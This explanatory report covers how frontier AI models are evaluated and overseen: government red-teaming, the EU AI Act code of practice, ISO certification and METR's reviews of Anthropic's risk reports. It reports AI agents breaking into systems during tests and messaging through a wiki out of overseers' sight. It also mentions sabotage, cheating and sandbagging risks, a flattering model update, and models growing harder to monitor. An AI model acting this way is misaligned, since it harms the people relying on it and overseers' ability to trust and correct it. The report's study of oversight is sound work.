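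The network designed these exercises to improve methods, so they do not provide a general figure for how far two teams' results will differ. Chance alone can produce a large gap. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 3 to 56 per cent. If the true rate is 20 per cent and two countries each make ten attempts in the same way, each has an 11 per cent chance (0.8^10) of seeing no success. There is then about a 19 per cent chance (2 × 0.11 × 0.89) that one government would report that the model can take over a company network while the other would report that it could not do so in any of its tests.

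Differences in method come on top of this:

| Detail | How it can make a model look safer |
|---|---|
| Safeguards | The model refuses tasks that it could do |
| Token budget | The test stops before the model succeeds |
| Starting access | The model has to break in first |
| Language | The testers use only the language with the strongest safeguards |
| Judge | An automated judge misses harmful answers |

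A reader comparing a Japanese red-team report with a British one should therefore check these details before comparing success rates. If the details differ, or one report omits them, a lower success rate is not evidence of a safer model. A report that a specific attack worked is much more useful to other institutes, because they can try to repeat the attack.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has begun to write down common practice. Its first results include *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which starts with how to define the purpose of an evaluation and choose the tests. Automated tests are the easiest part of an evaluation to standardise because institutes can share the code, whereas a human red-teamer's improvisation is much harder to copy.

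Another difficulty is that the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, is not on the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises. The listed participants are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and Britain.

### Expertise against consent

Government institutes can do some things that private reviewers usually cannot. Testers may need secret knowledge to judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work. A company's own staff may not be allowed to have that knowledge, and the company could hardly publish the test questions. The NSA's classified benchmarks and the American centre's classified testing solve this problem. Zero Energy likewise benefited from the experience of an agency that deals with real attacks on British networks.

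An institute is also closer to fully independent than most outside testers. The British institute designed Zero Energy itself and disclosed its own mistake when it published the results. The test is also cheap to run, at about $2,000 for twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. But building the range took five months of skilled work, and within days the models were handling it with apparent ease.

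The company decides whether to take part, which weakens this kind of testing. If it dislikes an institute's last report, it can supply the next model later, for a shorter time or with the safeguards on. Knowing this, the institute may hesitate to publish embarrassing findings. There is no sign that the British institute withheld such findings about OpenAI in 2026, but readers see only the tests that took place.

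Institutes don't need anyone's consent to test models with downloadable weights. The AI Security Institute tests such models, and found in 2025 that they were six to ten months behind the leading closed models in hacking. By its next assessment the gap had narrowed. But if the developer hasn't shared a model in advance, the institute can start testing only after release, when nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

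Governments can also weaken their own institutes. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The centre's officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Some observers hope this will bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear politicians will soften its findings to please the industry.

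Keeping dangerous findings secret is sensible, but the American centre withholds more than that. If only the government and the developer know the result, the government has verified the developer's claim, but everyone else has to trust them both. The centre could publish the name of each model it tested, the dates, the kind of access and whether the developer received the results before release, without revealing any weaknesses. Anyone could then check a company's claim to the OECD that a government institute took part in its red-teaming.

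## A voluntary code backed by a regulator: the EU Code of Practice

The British and American institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The AI Act, a 2024 EU law, gives the European Commission stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents about a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, demand access to the model itself, and fine a company that refuses. The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) (the EU code) describes how developers can comply with the Act, but signing it is voluntary.

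### Why companies sign

Under the AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Companies whose models pose a "systemic risk", meaning a danger that could spread widely through society, must also evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

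These duties apply whether or not a company signs the code. A signatory can point to the code to show how it complies, while any other company has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm AKD, therefore says signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty. Signing does not give them immunity, because the code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

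The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Microsoft also signed. Meta refused in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, calling the copyright rules an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation.

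### What the Commission can enforce

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A later amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change these dates. For models already on the market in August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027 (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

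The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises the companies. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, lists its main powers:

| Article of the AI Act | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a company to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

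A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million. Cornelißen points out that the Commission can also fine a company for a false, incomplete or misleading answer. By contrast, a company that gives a false answer about red-teaming in the OECD's questionnaire risks at most losing its listing.

According to the European Commission's AI Act help page, the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and reserves its formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not enough.

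### Three Hiroshima phrases and their EU counterparts

| Subject | Hiroshima code | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| External testing | Developers should use "independent external testing measures" | Signatories must have independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, with two exceptions |
| Traceability of datasets | Developers "should seek to enable" it | Developers must document where training data came from and how they selected and cleaned it |
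| Records of decisions | Developers "should seek to enable" traceability of decisions | Signatories must explain to the AI Office how they decided to release a model with systemic risk, and keep track of key decisions about risk |

The requirement in the second row comes from the Act itself and binds almost every developer of a general-purpose model, though the Act exempts free and open-source models from this documentation unless they pose a systemic risk. The other two rows come from the code's safety chapter, so a company that has not signed the code may propose a different way to reach the same result.

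### Testing, and who may do it

The EU code again lists red-teaming as only one example of a testing method, alongside benchmarks and simulations. But Article 55 of the Act requires companies to conduct and document "adversarial testing" of models with systemic risk, so benchmarks alone would not be enough. Under the code, testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. They must also attack the safeguards, for instance by retraining the model to ignore them, and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms.

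Signatories must complete a full assessment before they put a model on the market, and run lighter tests at "trigger points" that they define themselves. This is more precise than the "several checkpoints" of the Hiroshima code, but the list of risks is narrower than Hiroshima's. Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but only on a systemic scale.

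The European Commission's code defines "independent external", which the G7 did not. An evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management, and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. This leaves some doubt about whether paid testers qualify. A large laboratory that earns a small part of its income from OpenAI plausibly could, but a start-up whose only customer is OpenAI very likely could not.

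A signatory may do without outside evaluators in two cases:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other conditions, it must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must not foresee any materially different way in which it could cause harm.
- The company searched early and found nobody qualified. A public call open for 20 business days is the code's example of such a search. The company then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

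The first exception doesn't normally cover a developer's most capable new model, because that model scores higher than its predecessors. The exception can cover a weaker model, even if the earlier model used for comparison came out before the code existed and was never tested by outsiders.

Outside evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience in testing models, and proper security. For evaluation teams in general, the code gives examples of suitable qualifications, such as holding a relevant doctorate, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or having three years' experience in the field. A brief, informal test by a few employees without such qualifications would no longer be enough.

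The code also calls for evaluators to receive, as appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its written reasoning, relevant training data and earlier test results. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The British institute's November test of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days, but the 20 days include time for designing the test, and the institute had already built its simulated network.

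Even so, developers keep a good deal of control over outside evaluators' access to their models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. They criticise the code for requiring "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice.

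For testing after release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, and may not retaliate against those who test responsibly and publish what they find. Signatories can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, whereas the Hiroshima code leaves the timing entirely to the developer.

### Training data: a form and a public summary

The Act requires a company to document the type and provenance of its training data, the number of data points, and how it obtained, selected and cleaned them. The transparency chapter of the EU code provides a Model Documentation Form for this purpose. The AI Office can ask to see the form, and companies that build products on the model receive parts of it.

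This describes the data in bulk. A company can report that 60 per cent of its text came from a web crawl and that it filtered out duplicates, without being able to say whether a particular photograph or blog post was included. The record for the bird photograph, with its date, licence and hash, goes well beyond what the form requires. The form still secures more than the Hiroshima code does, because a company with no record of its sources could not complete it truthfully.

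The public sees only the summary of training content. In the Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used and describe other sources, such as licensed material, user data and synthetic data. For material collected from the web, they list the top 10 per cent of domain names by the amount of content taken from each, so a developer that collected pages from two million domains would name 200,000. Small companies may list fewer. The list would probably include a newspaper's site, but a photographer whose small website was missing from it could not tell whether her work had been used.

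Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that by August 2026 many developers had provided only sketchy information about their data, or none.

### The model report and the decision to release

For every model with systemic risk, signatories must send the AI Office a model report by the time they put it on the market. In the report, the company

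- justifies why it considers the risks acceptable, and under what conditions this would no longer hold;
- describes how it decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision;
- gives all the test results that matter for understanding the risks, and explains how it obtained them;
- attaches available reports by outside evaluators, or explains why there were none.

It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office may request more. Five samples would probably reveal a common problem but not a rare one. If a model cheated in 20 per cent of test runs, the chance that at least one of the five would show it is about 67 per cent (1 − 0.8^5). If it cheated in 1 per cent of runs, the chance is about 5 per cent.

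A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version at once. Google's first safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came out 22 days after the model's release, so it would have just missed that deadline. Calling the release "experimental" would probably not have helped, because the Act also covers models that companies supply free of charge. The public might still have waited just as long, because signatories have to publish a summary of the report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the code sets no date for it.

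Signatories must keep descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years after release, and records of serious incidents for at least five. They must also keep track of "key decisions" about risk, but it is unclear whether the ten-year rule, which comes earlier in the text, applies to these decisions. Companies may wait to compile the information until the AI Office asks for it, and the code does not require them to record testers' objections on the day of the decision.

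The code is clearer about who should be responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets this part and offers a checklist. It concentrates on the division of tasks within a company, where it sees the greatest need for clarification, and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. There are four tasks, and a company can count on having divided them properly if it follows this pattern:

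| Task | What it involves | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk | A committee of the board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to incidents | Executives in charge of research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking on them | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who is not responsible for research or products |
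| Assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | The head of internal audit, for example, with outside help "as appropriate" |

If a company with these arrangements released something like OpenAI's flattering update, the AI Office could at least find out which executive was responsible for the risk and who was supposed to check on them. But the code gives neither the chief risk officer nor the auditor an explicit right to stop a release. The code might not have covered that update, since OpenAI could have argued that flattery was not a systemic risk.

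### The first months of supervision

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, concludes that the office now expects them either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

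Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the safety questions covered how companies protect against theft, what access outside evaluators get, what companies do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not say who had received the safety questions, but she said the Commission had left out some developers with which it was already in close contact.

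By mid-October the AI Office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by Euronews. In November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

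On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could begin before the end of the month. The Commission has not announced any fine or recall under these rules, although its spokesman said in September that a recall was possible in extreme cases.

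Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the break-ins, probably because they happened during the companies' own tests, whereas the Act regulates models that a company puts on the EU market. The argument that it doesn't apply is weaker for signatories, because the code covers a model's whole life, including its development.

Under the code, companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when they learn of their model's involvement. Anthropic discovered the January break-in only in August, so a report within five days of that discovery would have been on time. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had submitted a report about its agents' use of a wiki as a message board, but Cornelißen notes that the spokesman would not say when it had arrived. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the incident promptly.

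### Too much burden or too much discretion

Meta's complaint that the code goes beyond the Act has some substance. Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not mention outside evaluators. The Act mentions them only in its preamble, which says they should be used "as appropriate", while the code requires them with two exceptions. But the code is voluntary, so a company that considers this rule excessive can decline to sign, as Meta did, and try to persuade the AI Office that its internal tests are good enough.

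A more practical objection is that there are too few evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, warned that few outside organisations could test the most advanced models rigorously and securely, and that technical standards were lacking. The exception for companies that search for an evaluator without success solves this problem for the companies, but it may leave the models that are hardest to test without any outside testing.

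The code involves considerable paperwork, but its safety chapter applies to only a few developers, and smaller companies may report in less detail. Some of the work also serves other purposes. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of the questions in the OECD's second questionnaire concern matters the EU rules also cover. Of these, 58 per cent (a little under half of all the questions) align strongly or partly with the EU requirements.

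Critics on the other side think the code leaves too much to the companies. A signatory sets its own risk thresholds, chooses the evaluators, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and writes the report. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about test results and computing power.

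The case for discretion is that fixed rules would soon be out of date. A hacking test that was too hard for every model in July 2025 may be easy for the leading ones today, so a list of compulsory tests would need constant revision. Signatories also have to justify their choices to an authority that can reject them, a constraint with no equivalent in the Hiroshima code or the Seoul commitments.

How much the code constrains developers depends on how well the AI Office can check what it receives. After OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, one of the lawmakers who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post (Yicai, 2026). He called on the office to use its powers more actively. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a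 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, and by September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But a team of 36 can repeat only a few of the companies' tests, and for most of the others it will probably have to rely on the model report and its samples.

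## Independent audits: certificates, reviews and proposed assurance levels

The EU's AI Office cannot repeat most of the tests that companies describe to it, and private examiners could do some of that work. Some already certify developers or review their risk reports. In January 2026 a group led by Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, proposed much deeper audits. An examination's value depends on what the examiner sees and what the conclusion covers. The sentence "External experts red-teamed this model before release" is a useful test case because it could appear in almost any system card.

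### What an ISO certificate covers

A developer can pay a certification firm to confirm that it meets ISO/IEC 42001. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* calls this the first international standard for managing AI responsibly. The standard dates from December 2023 and applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, so the maker of a leading model and a hospital that buys a chatbot could hold the same certificate.

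The standard covers an organisation's *management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to control its work. The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditor reviews the system's documents and design. LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a certification firm's note for clients, lists the AI policy, its objectives and the scope of the system among the items to review. In the second, the auditor checks whether the organisation does what its documents describe. Vanta's *Preparing for ISO 42001 certification*, from a company that sells compliance software, puts the first stage at a couple of days and the second at one to three weeks or more. Interviewees include senior managers and the owners of AI products.

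An auditor with two weeks has to work from samples. Suppose a developer has a rule that outsiders must red-team every major release, and it has made twelve. The auditor might pick two, ask for the contracts and the testers' reports, and interview the person who dealt with the findings. If the evidence is complete, she can confirm that the rule exists and that the company followed it for those two releases. She would not repeat any of the attacks, and she would have little basis for judging whether the testers were competent.

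A developer without such a rule could probably still get the certificate. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that standards of this type focus on organisational practices, whereas laws such as the EU's AI Act target individual systems. The certificate covers the management system and does not certify that any model is safe. For example, an auditor could have found OpenAI's release procedure in order, and the company's April 2025 model update would have been just as sycophantic.

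Firms that certify AI management systems have strict rules to follow, while reviewers who look at the models themselves have no comparable set. ISO (2025) published a separate standard for these firms in July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, which accreditation bodies use to check them. One of these bodies, India's NABCB, quotes the rule on conflicts of interest in its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS* (2026): a certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. The standard also covers how long an audit should take and when to suspend a certificate, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025).

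### METR's review of a risk report

In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Claude models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The non-profit METR examined this argument in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), working from 6 March to 27 April. Anthropic gave METR an unpublished supplement with an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring the pace of its own research, and the questions from a staff survey. METR's staff could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

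Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The central question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. At first, three employees thought this was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

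Anthropic published that five employees had changed their minds or misunderstood the question. METR later learned in private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered it, so the accurate result was fifteen noes and one missing answer. No outside reader could have discovered the missing answer.

METR also criticised the design of the survey. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 40 per cent had to give the same answer as one who put it at zero. The title and wording may have nudged staff towards ruling the danger out. And since Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, the number of worried employees could fall but not rise. METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason to suspect strong pressure.

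METR also disputed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model could not *fully* automate research. It objected that AI progress could still speed up enormously if models ran all the experiments and humans only chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the months in which people had used Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. METR adds that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. This is a sensible way to assess a model already in use, but a reviewer who has to decide before release has no record of public use to rely on.

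A review can also lead a company to correct its account. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes an earlier exercise on the risk that Opus 4.6 might deliberately undermine its developer's work. METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points and learned, for instance, that an automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4 per cent of the tasks, and that staff had then done a basic check of those by hand. After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

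### Did outsiders red-team the model?

A reviewer of a risk report could ask to see the red-team's findings, and might notice if the company had exaggerated them. But METR judged whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusions, and much of that evidence came from Anthropic. The testers would be a better source for confirming that outsiders had tested a model.

The public can tell that outside experts examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. METR tested the model over ten business days of remote access and published a summary in September (METR, 2026). It measured how much the model could accelerate AI research, mainly by giving it long and difficult tasks. METR did not try to break the model's safeguards, and it said it did not assess the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety thresholds. A developer could truthfully write in a system card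 that "external experts evaluated this model before release", and many readers would take this to mean red-teaming.

Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, though METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text. The test was therefore external but not fully independent.

### Vetoes and redactions

Anthropic's control over what METR may publish has varied:

| Subject of METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | What Anthropic could do | What it removed |
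|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, answers to questions | Redact or veto | One minor point reworded |
| Automated research, February report | Unpublished supplement, answers to questions | Redact or veto | Nothing |
| Misalignment, August report | The internal report only | Redact or veto | Nothing |
| Acceleration of AI research, October | Extensive internal data | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

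A veto over publication can influence a reviewer even if the company never uses it, because the reviewer knows the company might block an unwelcome review. In the first two cases, Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would at least have noticed if it had never been published.

The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) has no redactions, but they call it relatively lightweight and based it on Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic's redactions were heaviest where METR had the most access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the missing details could help its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about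 risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers cannot settle this disagreement between METR and Anthropic without the evidence, so the best remedy is probably a second reviewer with the same access as METR.

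METR has tried looser terms with several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies could redact their own secrets but had no right to approve the public report. Each could also leave at any point without public notice, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company dropped out.

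### The proposal for full audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to verify developers' claims and judge their systems and practices against relevant standards, with secure access to whatever non-public information this requires. On the day the paper appeared, Brundage announced a non-profit institute, AVERI, to promote the idea (Fortune, 2026). Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute plans some pilot audits but does not aim to become a regular auditor.

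The proposal starts from the premise that an auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the company. A developer may have a well-protected public chatbot but also an internal version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions, or it may change a filter a week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse once the conditions behind them no longer hold.

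They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit:

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Main evidence | Deception it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Tests of several versions, a few internal documents, the company's own statements | No intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of logs and training data, records of decisions, interviews, a partial view inside the model | Selective use of good results, but not a long-running cover-up |
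| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Full access to models, data and internal messages about safety, with constant monitoring | Most concealment, unless it is extremely sophisticated |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, checks of the hardware, surprise inspections, several separate teams | Even fairly small hidden training runs, but not entirely new tricks |

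The paper stresses that the costs are very uncertain. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. According to the paper, AAL-2 could be feasible by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly in 2027, if investment began soon.

At AAL-1, an auditor checking the sentence about red-teaming would largely have to trust the company. She could read a summary of the exercise and run some attacks herself, but she might not notice if the company had made up the number of hours the testers worked.

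At AAL-2, an auditor could read the release checklist, interview the staff who received the findings, and check that customers use the same model that external testers examined. She would also repeat a sample of the company's internal tests. If a developer reports 60 tests and has embellished three, an auditor who repeats ten at random has about a 43 per cent chance of including at least one of the three. She could also easily miss an unfavourable red-team report that managers had kept out of the files.

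An auditor at AAL-3 could look for that report in internal messages and interview anyone who might have seen it. AAL-4 is for cases in which the company might tamper with the records or the monitoring equipment. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat. AAL-4 would be excessive for an ordinary claim about red-teaming.

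AAL-2 is also the lowest level at which an auditor could assess traceability in much depth. The auditor would have samples of the training data, the logs and the decision records, and could try to trace one release back through them. AAL-3 would add cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, which depends on methods still being researched.

### Whether anyone has passed such an audit

Brundage and colleagues wrote in January that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, "does not yet exist". Yet they count METR (2025), a review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage, among the first AAL-1 audits. Both can be true if AAL-1 is only the first step towards the full auditing they envisage, and they concede that some professions would not call such limited work an audit. Three of the paper's many co-authors work at METR, so the classification is not entirely disinterested.

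By early December 2026 there was no public sign that any developer had completed an audit at AAL-2. Neither METR's October assessment nor its exercise with four companies was a general check of a developer's claims. The October assessment had the necessary depth in places, but it dealt with a single question about one company. The four-company exercise covered whole organisations, though only for the risk that AI agents might run inside them without permission.

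Auditors also need specific claims to verify. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside work so far has measured what models can do, partly because developers rarely make claims specific enough to confirm or refute. An auditor at AAL-2 could check a claim about red-teaming in an afternoon if it gave dates, hours and the version tested, and if the records existed.

### Who pays and who chooses

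METR takes no payment for its evaluations and reviews, though its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but another remains because METR needs the companies' goodwill to continue. METR acknowledges in the report on four companies that, to preserve working relationships, it challenged relatively few redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Few auditors are so frank, which is a reason to trust METR more, but the admission is also good evidence that voluntary access affects what a reviewer writes.

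This problem is worse for paid auditors. Enron and Wirecard collapsed in accounting scandals that their auditors had failed to prevent, and Brundage and colleagues cite both as warnings about audit firms that depend on a few large clients. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it brings in 10 or 15 per cent of their fees. Under a 15 per cent limit, a firm that audited only leading AI developers would need at least seven clients of equal size, and there are hardly that many. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could also take on other work.

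The paper also lists insurers, a regulator-run fund, an industry levy and large customers as other sources of funding. Insurers have the clearest interest in accurate findings, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But there is little evidence on how well any of these arrangements works, and the paper does not choose between them.

The choice of auditor matters as much as the fee, because a company that picks its own auditor can avoid strict ones even if none of them charges. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of management, can request an outside review of the risk report. It had not done so for the August 2026 edition, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). If the trust appointed the reviewer and received the unedited review, management would have less influence over both, at very little extra cost.

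### Too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessments of the most advanced AI, many of them for governments. Much of the relevant expertise is inside the AI companies, and many experts own shares in them. The paper proposes barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but letting other team members take part if they disclose their shares. It also proposes training academics and combining small specialist groups under one lead auditor who is responsible for the result.

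The British government tried to expand the wider market for checking AI systems. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies that together added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It expected this to grow to over £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed the barriers to using AI. But independent firms were a relatively small part of this market, and a company that checks recruitment software for bias may not be able to judge whether a model could help someone make a virus.

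The roadmap mainly proposed building an auditing profession, with a code of ethics and a skills framework as steps towards certifying individual auditors. Certification would help buyers recognise competent auditors, but it would not give those auditors access to developers' files. The government that published the roadmap left office in 2026, so whether the plans go ahead depends on its successors.

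Brundage and colleagues go further and call for a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the American board that Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The new body would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw the accreditation of firms that did poor work. Accreditation bodies already provide a simpler version of this oversight for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Auditors could start working through a checklist to satisfy the inspectors, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want to leave room for professional judgement.

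### Secrets and lawsuits

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, since an auditor who works for several of them could carry a trade secret from one to another. Companies planning a merger reduce this risk by letting a small, separate team read their files under controlled conditions, and AI auditors could use similar teams. Software may eventually help too. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested a protected computing environment in which neither side can see the other's confidential material, but so far only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

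Auditors need protection as well. A developer could sue over a critical finding that drove away customers or lowered its share price, and an auditing firm is usually much smaller than the company it examines. Auditors therefore have a rational incentive to turn down the riskiest systems, where an independent opinion would be most valuable.

Testers who work without a contract are more likely to be suspended or taken to court, because red-teaming often means doing what a company's terms of service forbid. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a developer would notice someone splitting a harmful project into innocent-looking parts and spreading them over five accounts. To find out, she has to open five accounts and do the same. She could ask the company for permission first, but it might then treat her accounts differently and spoil the test.

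Brundage and colleagues recommend a *safe harbour*, a rule that would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and from having their accounts blocked, if they report flaws responsibly and do not misuse any data. Developers could offer most of this protection now by publishing a promise on their websites, as many software companies already do for people who report security flaws. Signatories of the EU code have promised not to retaliate against responsible testing after release, but the Hiroshima code contains no such promise.

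Protection from liability should have limits. If the law shielded auditors from all liability and also shielded any developer that had passed an audit, the victims of a dangerous model might have nobody to sue. Developers would then have reason to prefer careless audits, which would be cheaper and protect them just as well.
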